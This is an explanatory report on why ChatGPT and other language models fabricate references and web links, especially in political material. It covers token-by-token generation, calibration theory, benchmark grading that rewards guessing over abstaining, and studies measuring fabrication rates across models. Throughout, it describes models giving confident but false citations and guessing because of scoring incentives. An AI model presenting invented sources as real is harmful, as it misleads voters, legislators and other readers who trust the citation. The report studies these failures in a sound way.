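# Fabricated Sources and Non-Existent Links in ChatGPT Output, and Their Use in Political Content

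## How ChatGPT produces a source, and the ways a source can be false

ChatGPT is a chatbot from the American company OpenAI. It answers questions and drafts text, often with references to newspaper articles, academic studies, official reports or web pages. Some of these references are to articles or studies that nobody wrote. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists fabricated studies and citations among the errors users should expect. Such an error is usually called a hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as a plausible but false statement from a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. Other companies' models make the same error. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models from eight developers could supply missing references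 for medical texts, and every model invented some.

In this report, political content means campaign material, policy papers, submissions to legislatures, and writing that looks like news, whoever produced it. A citation in such text implies that anyone can check the claim, and a voter or legislator may trust the claim for that reason without opening the source. If the source does not exist, the citation is misleading even if the claim is true.

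### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model uses the user's question and any part of the answer already written to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". Because the choice is partly random, the same question can produce different answers.

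The probability of a passage of tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ is the product P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁), where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The product does not measure whether the passage is true.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the model over an enormous collection of text, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant, partly with material from human trainers. It can also encourage abstention, such as declining to answer or saying "I don't know." Models still often guess, and OpenAI's researchers attribute this to how developers train and grade them.

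ChatGPT generates references the same way it generates any other text. The model has no internal library catalogue, and according to OpenAI it stores no copies of its training text, only parameters that reflect patterns in it. It can still remember a source by giving a high probability to the right sequence of tokens, and text that recurs often enough can come out almost word for word. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produce 100 references to computer-science papers and found near-perfect reproduction for papers with about 1,250 citations or more.

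### From memory or by web search

ChatGPT can write a citation from memory, using only its parameters, or it can use web search. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, it searches by rewriting the question into one or more queries and sending them to a search provider, sometimes following up with narrower queries after the first results come back. The retrieved material is added to the text that the model is continuing. The model still writes token by token, but it now has a real headline and address to copy. According to OpenAI's guide for software developers, the output includes a link in the running text and a separate record that holds the page's address and title and marks where in the answer the model used the page. A deep research agent works the same way, but it makes many searches in sequence and writes a long report with citations.

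A user can tell the model to search the web. Otherwise the model's output determines whether a search takes place, and models differ widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected conversations donated by 310 ChatGPT users. Web search occurred in 42,273 of 690,754 exchanges, about 6%, though the share rose over time. The team also sent the same 1,000 user prompts to several models through developer interfaces. GPT-5.3-chat, an OpenAI model from March 2026, searched on 140 of them, OpenAI's older o4-mini on 634, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. The trade site Search Engine Land reported that ChatGPT ran no searches even for some prompts that sounded current.

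ChatGPT can still answer partly from memory when it searches the web. Amani and colleagues found answers that mixed retrieved facts with claims that no search result supported, and those claims scored poorly for accuracy. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, warn that commercial products may also write web addresses from memory instead of taking them from pages they retrieved. In their audit, they found that search-equipped systems produced addresses with no trace of a page.

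Someone who reads ChatGPT's text after a writer has copied it into a leaflet or a briefing usually cannot tell whether ChatGPT found a source by searching or produced it from memory. Inside ChatGPT, the main clue is a "Sources" button under the answer, although Search Engine Roundtable reported in *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026) that the button had sometimes moved into a menu. The button is not copied with the text. Copying occasionally leaves a ChatGPT trace in the document, a string such as "oaicite" or "utm_source=chatgpt.com", which shows that the text came through ChatGPT but not that the source is real. The date of a document helps a little. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) announced the present search feature for subscribers on October 31, 2024, and OpenAI opened it to everyone in February 2025, so a false citation in a text from early 2023 probably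 came from memory.

### The parts of a citation

Suppose that a campaign leaflet in the town of Harrowford says the council closed two libraries to pay for higher councillors' allowances, and gives this source:

> "Council votes to close two branch libraries", *Harrowford Courier*, 14 March 2025, harrowfordcourier.example/news/local/council-votes-close-branch-libraries-48213907

The town, newspaper, article and address are made up for illustration, and no real site can use the ending ".example". The citation has six parts, and a model can get some of them right by imitation more easily than others.

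| Part | In the example | What a model needs to get it right |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet | *Harrowford Courier* | Mostly pattern: many local papers join a town's name to "Courier", "Gazette" or "Herald". Whether this town has a *Courier* is a fact. |
| Headline | "Council votes to close two branch libraries" | Pattern for the style and subject; memory for the exact words |
| Date | 14 March 2025 | Pattern for the format and perhaps the year; memory for the day |
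| Domain | harrowfordcourier.example | Mostly pattern: the paper's name without the space |
| Path | /news/local/council-votes-close-branch-libraries | Mostly pattern: common section names, then words from the headline with hyphens |
| Article number | 48213907 | Memory, or a copy from a search result |

OpenAI makes the same distinction in general terms. Errors in spelling and matching parentheses disappear as models grow because both follow consistent rules, but a model can only guess at an arbitrary fact it has not learned, such as a pet's birthday. The article number is this kind of fact. Even if the site numbers its articles in order, so that the first three digits can be inferred from the date, the other five leave 100,000 possibilities.

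Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik (2023), in *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers*, put 160 questions about farming to the version of ChatGPT then online and tried to locate every reference it gave. The invented references were often partly correct. Many named real, respected journals, with volume and issue numbers that existed and matched the stated year. The page ranges fell within those issues but often didn't match where any article began and ended. Most links to government departments had the right domain and the right first part of the path but led to no page. Most of the working links were to Wikipedia, where an address is a fixed stem plus the name of the topic, so no part of it is arbitrary.

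Among the 68 references that named a real paper but got something wrong, Niimi found that titles and first authors became more accurate fairly early as papers gained citations. Co-authors and journal names began to improve only at around 1,000 citations, and accuracy on the year was unrelated to citations. Niimi attributes this pattern to repetition, since titles and lead authors recur all over the web, while volume and page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists. The study covers only computer science, but if repetition is the reason, models may also do poorly at citing local news, because few other pages repeat the details of a report on a council vote.

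The model fills in details it has not memorized with likely ones. When Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique, it gave a well-formed reference to a paper that does not exist. Some of the authors' names, the start of the title and the journal name each came from real publications.

### Fabricated, misdescribed and unsupported

If the *Harrowford Courier* never ran the article, the leaflet cites a fabricated source, meaning an article, study, book or report that does not exist. The newspaper, the council and even the vote may still be real.

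Some fabricated sources may be copied from earlier ones rather than newly invented. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 false citations from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found that one had already appeared in an early version of another paper. Ansari infers that a model learned the false citation in training and repeated it, but the evidence would look the same if an author had copied it by hand. Fabricated sources usually seem to be new, however. In the experiment by Topaz and colleagues, 50 of the 69 test passages had been published with a fabricated reference, and when models fabricated a reference to fill the same gap, they generally produced a different one.

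Suppose the *Courier* did report the vote, but on 2 April and under another headline, and the article number belongs to a story about a school fair. The leaflet then cites a misdescribed source, which is a real work with wrong details. Among academic references, Topaz and colleagues found many that kept the real first author but invented the co-authors. Others had a real title but another paper's identifier. In one case, the title of a heart study came with a number that led to a paper on orthodontics.

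Even if every detail of the citation is correct, the article may report the vote but contain nothing about allowances. The leaflet then has an unsupported citation, one whose source is real but does not support the claim. Zuccon and colleagues found a mild case when they asked ChatGPT whether high pH reduces grain yields. It answered yes and cited a Wikipedia page that explained soil pH at length but did not directly support the answer. Searching the newspaper's archive can expose a fabricated source, and comparing the citation with the published record can expose a misdescribed one, but finding an unsupported citation requires reading the article.

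Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between fabricated and misdescribed sources. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates papers that do not exist from real papers with corrupted details, but some references keep so little of a real paper that they are hard to classify. One of Ansari's examples lists the same authors as a real 2020 paper on power systems but gives the wrong title, volume, issue and page range. Ansari counts it as a corrupted version of the real paper. Topaz and colleagues, who judge by the title, would count it as fabricated. They also classify a reference as "verifiable" when its title and identifier lead to the same real paper, even if the year and the co-authors are wrong. *CiteAudit* (2026), a test set for citation-checking software, labels any reference with two or more wrong fields as hallucinated. A percentage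 of "hallucinated references" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the study classified real works with wrong details.

### When the link fails

The web address should be classified separately from the source, because whether a link works does not establish whether the source is sound. A dead link is an address that returns an error for any reason. The leaflet's link is expired if the *Courier* once had a page at that address and lost it when it rebuilt its website, and non-existent if there is no sign that a page ever existed there.

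Rao and colleagues use archived web pages to distinguish expired links, which they call "stale", from non-existent ones, which they call "hallucinated". They first request each address with a program and set aside those that refuse the request, since many publishers block automated requests to pages that open normally in a browser. They then look up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and count the link as expired if the archive holds a copy and as non-existent if it doesn't.

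The archive is incomplete, so a real page that it never saved looks invented. This mistake seems likely with pages on small local news sites. An invented page can also look real if the archive saved an error page that the website served as an ordinary one. For a single disputed article, the newspaper's own records are better evidence than the article's absence from the archive.

A working link can also mislead. Ansari describes a reference to a machine learning paper whose identifier opens a real paper with a different title and different authors. A reader who clicks and sees a real paper may look no further. In the Harrowford example, 48213907 could open the school fair story even though the *Courier* never reported a library vote. A program that tests only whether the address responds would accept the citation.

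## Theory: why training leads models to invent references

A model that has not memorized a citation fills the gaps with likely details. Most citations in its training text are real, so it is not obvious why training leads it to do this instead of declining to answer. Much of the theory on this point comes from Adam Kalai of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) showed that pretraining alone should produce false statements about certain kinds of fact. In 2025 OpenAI published a more general argument by Kalai, Vempala, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, which also covers post-training. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revised that argument for the journal *Nature* and added an experiment.

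### Calibration

The theory starts from calibration, a property of forecasts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. A forecaster can be calibrated without much skill, for example by announcing the yearly average chance of rain every morning.

Kalai and Vempala extend the idea to models that write text. They look at pieces of information instead of tokens, because people can word the same fact in many ways. If a model is calibrated, the statements that it produces with a probability of one in a million each also have an average frequency of one in a million in the kind of text that it learned from.

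Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration. It reduces the loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over real texts x, where p̂(x) is the model's probability for x. If the model gives some group of texts too little probability overall, multiplying every probability in the group by a number slightly above 1, and shrinking the others so that the total stays at 1, would lower the loss. A model flexible enough to make such adjustments should therefore be close to calibrated when pretraining ends. This fits OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the pretrained model was well calibrated and post-training made it less so.

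Predicting text well can conflict with producing true statements. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a named woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. People write such sentences, so a model that predicts well has to give them some probability. But if the model makes one up, it is almost certainly false.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala's result concerns arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody can work out from other facts by a rule. What a stranger ate for lunch is arbitrary, for example, but the claim that 17 is less than 252,395 follows from arithmetic. They deliberately chose conditions that favor the model. Every training document is true and contains at most one fact, the documents are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and no user prompts the model with a question.

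Even a large collection of documents misses some facts. A method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next document contains a new fact as the share of documents so far whose fact appears nowhere else in the collection. If many facts have appeared only once, many others have probably not appeared yet.

A calibrated model has to assign about that much probability to statements that weren't in its training data. A model that assigned them none would be like a forecaster who predicts a 0% chance of rain on days when it rains 30% of the time. But nothing in the training data shows which of these statements are true, and plausible false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

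The resulting bound holds for at least 99% of possible training collections:

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, including those that repeat a fact. The bound also assumes that, after training, no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than another. Suppose a model learns from 10,000 documents, each containing one item of local news, and 3,000 of the items appear in only one document.

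| Term | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Once-seen share | Facts found in exactly one document, divided by n | 3,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.30 |
| Miscalibration | Distance between the model's probabilities and calibrated ones, from 0 to 1 | 0.02 (assumed) |
| 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) | Allowance for unseen statements that happen to be true | 0.0003 (assuming a million plausible falsehoods per fact) |
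| 7/√n | Allowance for luck in which documents the collection contains | 7 ÷ 100 = 0.07 |

The bound is 0.30 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.07, or about 0.21. At least 21% of the local news items that this model generates should be false, even though its training data contained no false ones. With a million documents and the same once-seen share, the last term shrinks to 0.007 and the minimum rises to about 27%. The bound also depends on the assumed number of plausible falsehoods per fact. With only a thousand, the third term would be 0.30 and the bound would be negative, so it would not imply any minimum error rate.

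Kalai and Vempala also show that nobody can guarantee a minimum error rate above the once-seen share for nearly calibrated models. People therefore often summarize the result as saying that a calibrated model errs at about the once-seen rate. Kalai and colleagues later proved a version that includes users' questions and allows the model to abstain, but it needs far more data to give a useful bound. To allow for chance, it subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This term is about 0.90 at N = 10,000, which leaves no bound in the example above, and about 0.015 at N = 100 million.

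### Published works, local stories and web addresses

As Kalai and Vempala acknowledge, the once-seen result does not explain most invented references to published work. Authors and publishers want readers, so even an uncited article tends to appear on the author's CV, on a university page and in several indexes. Few publications, apart from very recent ones, should therefore occur only once in a large training collection. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is "no inherent statistical necessity" for a model to invent titles.

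They suggest limited capacity as another cause. A model may have many more parameters than there are articles in the world, but those parameters also have to encode everything else the model learned. Kalai and colleagues reach the same view in *Nature* and add that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same training data. If so, looking a reference up should help even when it was in the training data. Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1 reproduced papers almost perfectly only when they had about 1,250 citations or more also supports this explanation, because a model would have seen a paper with a few hundred citations far more than once.

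Local news may be different. Invented local headlines have already featured in a Philadelphia election campaign, but neither theoretical paper examines such headlines, so applying the theory to them is an inference. Kalai and colleagues name obituaries and the notes of town meetings as likely to appear only once in training data. A small newspaper's report on a council vote seems similar, since few other pages repeat it. Some local stories do spread through news agencies and aggregators, but developers put considerable effort into removing duplicate pages from training collections, so a story that ran on five sites might survive in one copy.

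Exact web addresses are probably even closer to the once-seen case. In the *Harrowford Courier* example, a model could infer the domain and section name from patterns, but not the article number. People also name articles much more often than they write out their addresses. If a training collection keeps an article's text but drops its address, a model could learn the headline well and have nothing to learn the link from. Neither paper reports a count of headlines and addresses in the training data, which would be needed to settle how common this is.

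The request can also make a false answer more likely. Kalai and Vempala mention prompts that no true text can complete, such as a request for the names of fifteen elves in an invented place. A campaign worker who asks for a newspaper article supporting a false claim may be making such a request. The 2024 bound assumes no prompts, so it probably understates the errors in these cases.

### Recognizing a valid text and producing one

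OpenAI's 2025 argument covers both arbitrary facts and limited capacity. It compares generating text with the easier task of judging whether a finished text is valid. If a model's probabilities are a poor guide to validity, the model must also generate errors.

Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for the number of texts in each. Now make up a test. Half of it consists of valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half consists of errors picked from E at random. Any language model can take this test if the examiner counts a text as "valid" whenever the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|. Let err_iiv be the share of wrong verdicts ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and let err be the share of errors in what the model itself generates. Then:

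err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is a narrow measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold 1/|E| and the share of real text that does.

The factor of 2 comes from the way the test mixes valid texts and errors. Errors fill half of the test in equal shares, so each false text makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. A false text is wrongly judged valid when the model generates it with a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, which is at least twice the text's share of the test.

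The verdict is also wrong when a valid text falls below the threshold. If such texts make up a share q of real text, they make up q/2 of the test. A calibrated model then also has about q of its own output below the threshold. The valid texts there have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, since there are only |V| valid texts and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the threshold must be errors.

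Suppose that a model's probabilities misclassify 10% of the newspaper citations in a test, that plausible false citations outnumber real ones by a thousand to one, and that δ is 0.01. The model's error rate is then at least 0.20 − 0.001 − 0.01, or about 19%.

Decades of research on classification have shown why such judgments go wrong, and the inequality implies that the same causes lead to errors in generated text. One cause is that some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, and for these the inequality gives the once-seen bound as a special case. Another is that a model can be of a kind that cannot capture the pattern, however much data it has. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with old models that looked only at the previous two words. Such a model cannot tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind" when the pronoun came at the start of the sentence,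 so it errs at least half the time.

The network may also store the titles of published works badly, even when they were in the training data. This is a suggestion, since neither version of the paper measures err_iiv for references.

The inequality applies to calibrated models, so an uncalibrated model need not satisfy it. OpenAI's example is a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it would predict ordinary text terribly. Post-training could in principle move ChatGPT some way toward this behavior by teaching it to abstain where pretraining left it unreliable.

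### Why grading rewards a guess

OpenAI says this has only partly happened because of the way developers grade models. They compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." The paper compares this with a school exam on which a student loses nothing by bluffing. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks it examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth, WildBench, gave only partial credit.

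Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right about the title of an article. Ordinary grading gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing has an expected score of 0.4, compared with 0 for abstaining. Even with a 1% chance of being right, guessing would have the higher expected score.

The proposed remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence the examiner wants a model to have before it answers. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version misprints it as 2.) The same guess, with a 40% chance of being right, now has an expected score of 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, so abstaining, which scores 0, is better. At 75% confidence the two choices are equal, since 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, and above 75% guessing is better.

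Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show that accuracy scores can hide many errors. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of the questions and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a developer choosing between them by accuracy would pick o4-mini.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adapt to it, and to do this in the main benchmarks instead of in separate hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a simple safeguard, each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered every model's score, with GPT-5's falling from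 0.49 to 0.42. When the question stated a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard raised every score, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30.

Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the prompt stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment supports the claim that grading discourages developers from adopting safeguards, but it also shows that a warning in the prompt does not make these models cautious enough. The experiment did not include training any model under the new scoring.

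Web search does not remove the incentive to guess. If a search finds nothing and the grader gives no credit for admitting it, a guess still has the higher expected score. It is uncertain how far habits formed on short exam questions carry over to references, but a request for a source resembles such a question, because a well-formed citation looks more like a successful answer than "I found no such article" does.

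### Replies to the argument

The sharpest reply, *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), argues that changing how models are scored cannot fix the underlying cause. On this view, a language model cannot detect when it lacks the relevant facts. It can learn to produce "I don't know" in certain contexts, but only as another pattern of words. The safeguard in the *Nature* experiment is evidence against the strong form of this claim. Comparing two answers from the same model reduced errors, which would not have happened if the model's output were the same whether it had learned something or was making it up. The negative scores under the larger penalties support a weaker form of the claim, in which the signal exists but models use it poorly.

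Training experiments also suggest that models can learn to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models during training for abstaining. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

Abstaining can reduce hallucination, but a model that abstains too often is less useful. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests models' knowledge of people, places and other entities. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each matched the facts on 38.8% of questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%. Almost all of the difference came from abstention, as Llama declined to answer about 31% of questions and Gemma under 3%. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half, which the researchers consider too many for a useful assistant.

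*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) accepts that grading is one cause of hallucination but argues that hallucination is inevitable. Its main proof lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the true answer to the first question to differ from the first model's answer, the true answer to the second question to differ from the second model's answer, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong.

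OpenAI agrees that no model will answer every question correctly, but denies that this makes hallucination inevitable, because a model can abstain. The dispute is largely about whether abstention counts as failure. Either way, the proof matters little for invented references, because it does not show how often a model fails or on which requests. Mohsin and colleagues' argument about capacity is more relevant. A model of finite size cannot store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts exactly, which fits the cause that Kalai and Vempala suggested for invented publications. However, no one has proven that there are too many article titles for a large model to store.

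A narrower objection concerns how much new benchmarks would change, even if the point about incentives is right. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a benchmark's scoring affects training directly only if developers also train on that benchmark. Developers do this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and give no reward for a response without the right number. For benchmarks that developers don't train on, better scoring would work only indirectly, by influencing which methods and models developers keep.

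*I-CALM* (2026) adds the payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstention to an existing model's prompt, without changing its training or the benchmarks. An ordinary user could do the same.

### How often current models guess

The company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that scores models much as OpenAI's researchers recommend. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original form: 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which models answer from memory, with an instruction to abstain unless they are confident. The main score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

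hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, so a model can answer most questions correctly and still have a high rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version in use since October 2026, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67. Those two figures imply that it gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. Since it failed to answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate is roughly 57%.

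Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis reports the lowest rates, 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Effort is a setting for how much computation a model spends on an answer. Because the settings differ, small gaps mean little, but the gap between 4% and the roughly 57% for Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort is strong evidence that language models need not guess frequently.

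Progress since 2025 is harder to judge. Jackson and colleagues reported 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4, but the current version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the old and new figures are not comparable.

The questions behind these rates ask for short facts such as names, dates and amounts, so the rates don't measure how often models fabricate sources. The designers also filtered out questions that depend on publishing details or page numbers, except in fields such as law, where the exact text matters.

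## Experiments that ask models for references from memory

Researchers have measured fabrication by asking models for references without web search and then looking up each one. Most asked for academic papers, which are easy to check because a few large indexes cover most academic publishing. None set out to test references to political documents or local news, where fabrication may be more common because training data contains fewer copies of the real sources.

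### ChatGPT in 2023

Later studies often cite *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023), an early count of fabricated references. Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics, once with GPT-3.5, the free version at the time, and once with GPT-4, which required a paid subscription. The prompt asked for at least five scholarly sources. After searching for all 636 cited works, they concluded that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its sources and GPT-4 18%.

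The fabrication rate depended heavily on the type of source. GPT-4 fabricated 8% of the books it cited and 70% of the book chapters, though it cited only 23 chapters. When either model fabricated an article, it almost always placed it in a real journal, so checking that the journal existed would rarely have exposed the fabrication. GPT-3.5 also made a substantive error in 43% of its citations to real works and GPT-4 in 24%, most often in years, volumes and page numbers.

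A few of the topics were political, such as the effect of Brexit on the British economy. But 93% of the cited works were scholarly, as requested in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how ChatGPT would have cited newspapers or party documents on the same topics.

Zuccon and colleagues found a much higher rate of fabrication when they asked GPT-3.5 questions about farming. Of the 450 references it gave, 385 (86%) did not exist. The questions came from crop growers and agricultural scientists and were narrower than the student essay topics that Walters and Wilder used, which may explain much of the difference. The web addresses usually had the right domain, but only 34 existed. An agricultural scientist compared 50 of the real references with ChatGPT's answers and judged that 39 did not support what ChatGPT had said about them.

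Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2023), in *Trapping LLM "Hallucinations" Using Tagged Context Prompts*, tested web addresses on a larger scale. They asked seven OpenAI models questions on subjects from chess to dating and requested sources in the answers. The models produced 2,445 different addresses, and for every model substantially more addresses failed than worked. The failure count overstates the number of non-existent links because a program recorded a failure whenever a site did not return a page within two seconds. It therefore included slow sites, sites that block programs and expired links.

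Feldman and colleagues also checked titles and authors' names by hand in answers from two of the models. Most references were too vague to check, such as "Wikipedia". Among those they could check, GPT-4 got 17 right and 13 wrong, and GPT-3.5 got 8 right and 8 wrong. Both models did slightly better than they had with addresses. The team suggests that the words in a title are more strongly associated with one another than the arbitrary characters in an address.

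### Twenty-six models and a missing reference

In September 2026, Topaz and colleagues published a much broader comparison. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models for the missing reference's title, authors, journal, year and identifier. The models dated from March 2023 to May 2026 and had no web search. The team repeated the requests with two different wordings and collected 24,518 responses.

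A program then searched four indexes for each title, and a person reviewed every candidate match. A reference counted as verifiable if its title belonged to a real paper and at least one identifier led to that paper. It was a partial match if the title was real but no identifier led to the paper, and fabricated if the title matched nothing in the indexes. Responses in which the model declined to give a reference formed a fourth class.

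The table gives the results for OpenAI's main models and some contrasting ones, in percent. The last column is the share of verifiable references with a correct list of authors.

| Model | Released | Verifiable | Partial match | Fabricated | Declined | Authors correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 24.2 | 14.4 | 61.2 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.1 | 17.0 | 35.9 | 0.0 | 29.8 |
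| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 44.1 | 17.7 | 38.1 | 0.1 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 52.3 | 10.7 | 36.4 | 0.5 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 75.8 | 9.4 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 76.6 | 7.8 | 13.0 | 2.6 | 28.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 77.6 | 3.5 | 18.5 | 0.3 | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 34.8 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 52.1 | 73.5 |
| Ministral 3B | December 2025 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 98.4 | 0.0 | – |
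| All 26 models | | 30.9 | 12.0 | 55.4 | 1.7 | 51.7 |

The overall fabrication rate was 55.4%, but the rates for individual models ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model from the French company Mistral. OpenAI's main models hardly improved between May 2024 and December 2025. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, all released in that period, each fabricated between 35% and 39% of their references. The rate then fell to 14.5% with GPT-5.5, and part of that improvement may come from more recent training data.

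The five models first released in 2026 together fabricated references 35.3% of the time. About half of the fabricated references came from one model, Mistral Small, so the figure is a poor guide to what users of the leading products would have seen.

References to real papers often listed the wrong authors. Among verifiable references, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Wrong lists typically had the real first author followed by invented names. The team did not penalize lists shortened with "et al.", so the models could have left the invented names out. Recalling that a paper exists is evidently a separate ability from recalling who wrote it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 cited real papers about equally often, but Sonnet listed the authors correctly in 28.7% of them and Opus in 78.7%.

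Opus 4.6 got every checked field right in 54.6% of its responses, the best overall result among the 26 models. GPT-5.5 did so in 48.1%, and the average was 14.9%.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate in the test, 10.2%, partly because it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses. When it did give one, it fabricated it 21.3% of the time. GPT-5.5 almost never declined, and it fabricated a smaller share of the references it gave. Which model did better depends on how much harm a fabricated reference does. Suppose a model earns one point for each verifiable reference, loses a fixed penalty for each fabricated one, and gets nothing for a partial match or for declining. With the rates in the table, Opus 4.8 scores higher than GPT-5.5 only if the penalty is above about 9.5 points. Under the grading formula that OpenAI's researchers propose, a penalty of that size suits someone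 who wants a model to answer only when it is at least 90% confident. A campaign might reasonably want that if one false source would badly embarrass it.

Only Opus 4.8 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 often declined to give references, with Haiku 4.5 doing so in 14.9% of responses. The other 24 models each declined in fewer than 3% of responses, and 11 of them never did. This agrees with the theory that developers have had little incentive to teach models to abstain, although the experiment did not examine how developers trained or graded the models.

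The test may have been harder than an ordinary request, because 50 of the 69 passages originally carried a fabricated reference and some may make claims that no real paper supports. But any real paper counted as a success, even if it was unrelated to the passage. The results therefore cover fabricated and misdescribed sources, but not unsupported citations.

### Why another test gave different rates

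In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models to cite papers in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and reported "hallucination rates" from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Topaz and colleagues also tested five of these models, and the table compares the two sets of results in percent. Naser's strict and looser rates differ in how closely a reference had to match a real paper.

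| Model | Fabricated, Topaz and colleagues | Hallucinated, Naser (strict) | Hallucinated, Naser (looser) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.4 | 45.3 | 16.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 81.4 | 49.4 | 18.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.1 | 33.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 43.9 | 28.9 | 14.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.7 | 56.8 | 22.8 |

Naser's requests were easier than those of Topaz and colleagues, who requested a reference for one particular passage. Naser asked for influential papers on broad topics such as antibiotic resistance or wind loads on bridges, so a model could answer with whichever papers it had memorized best.

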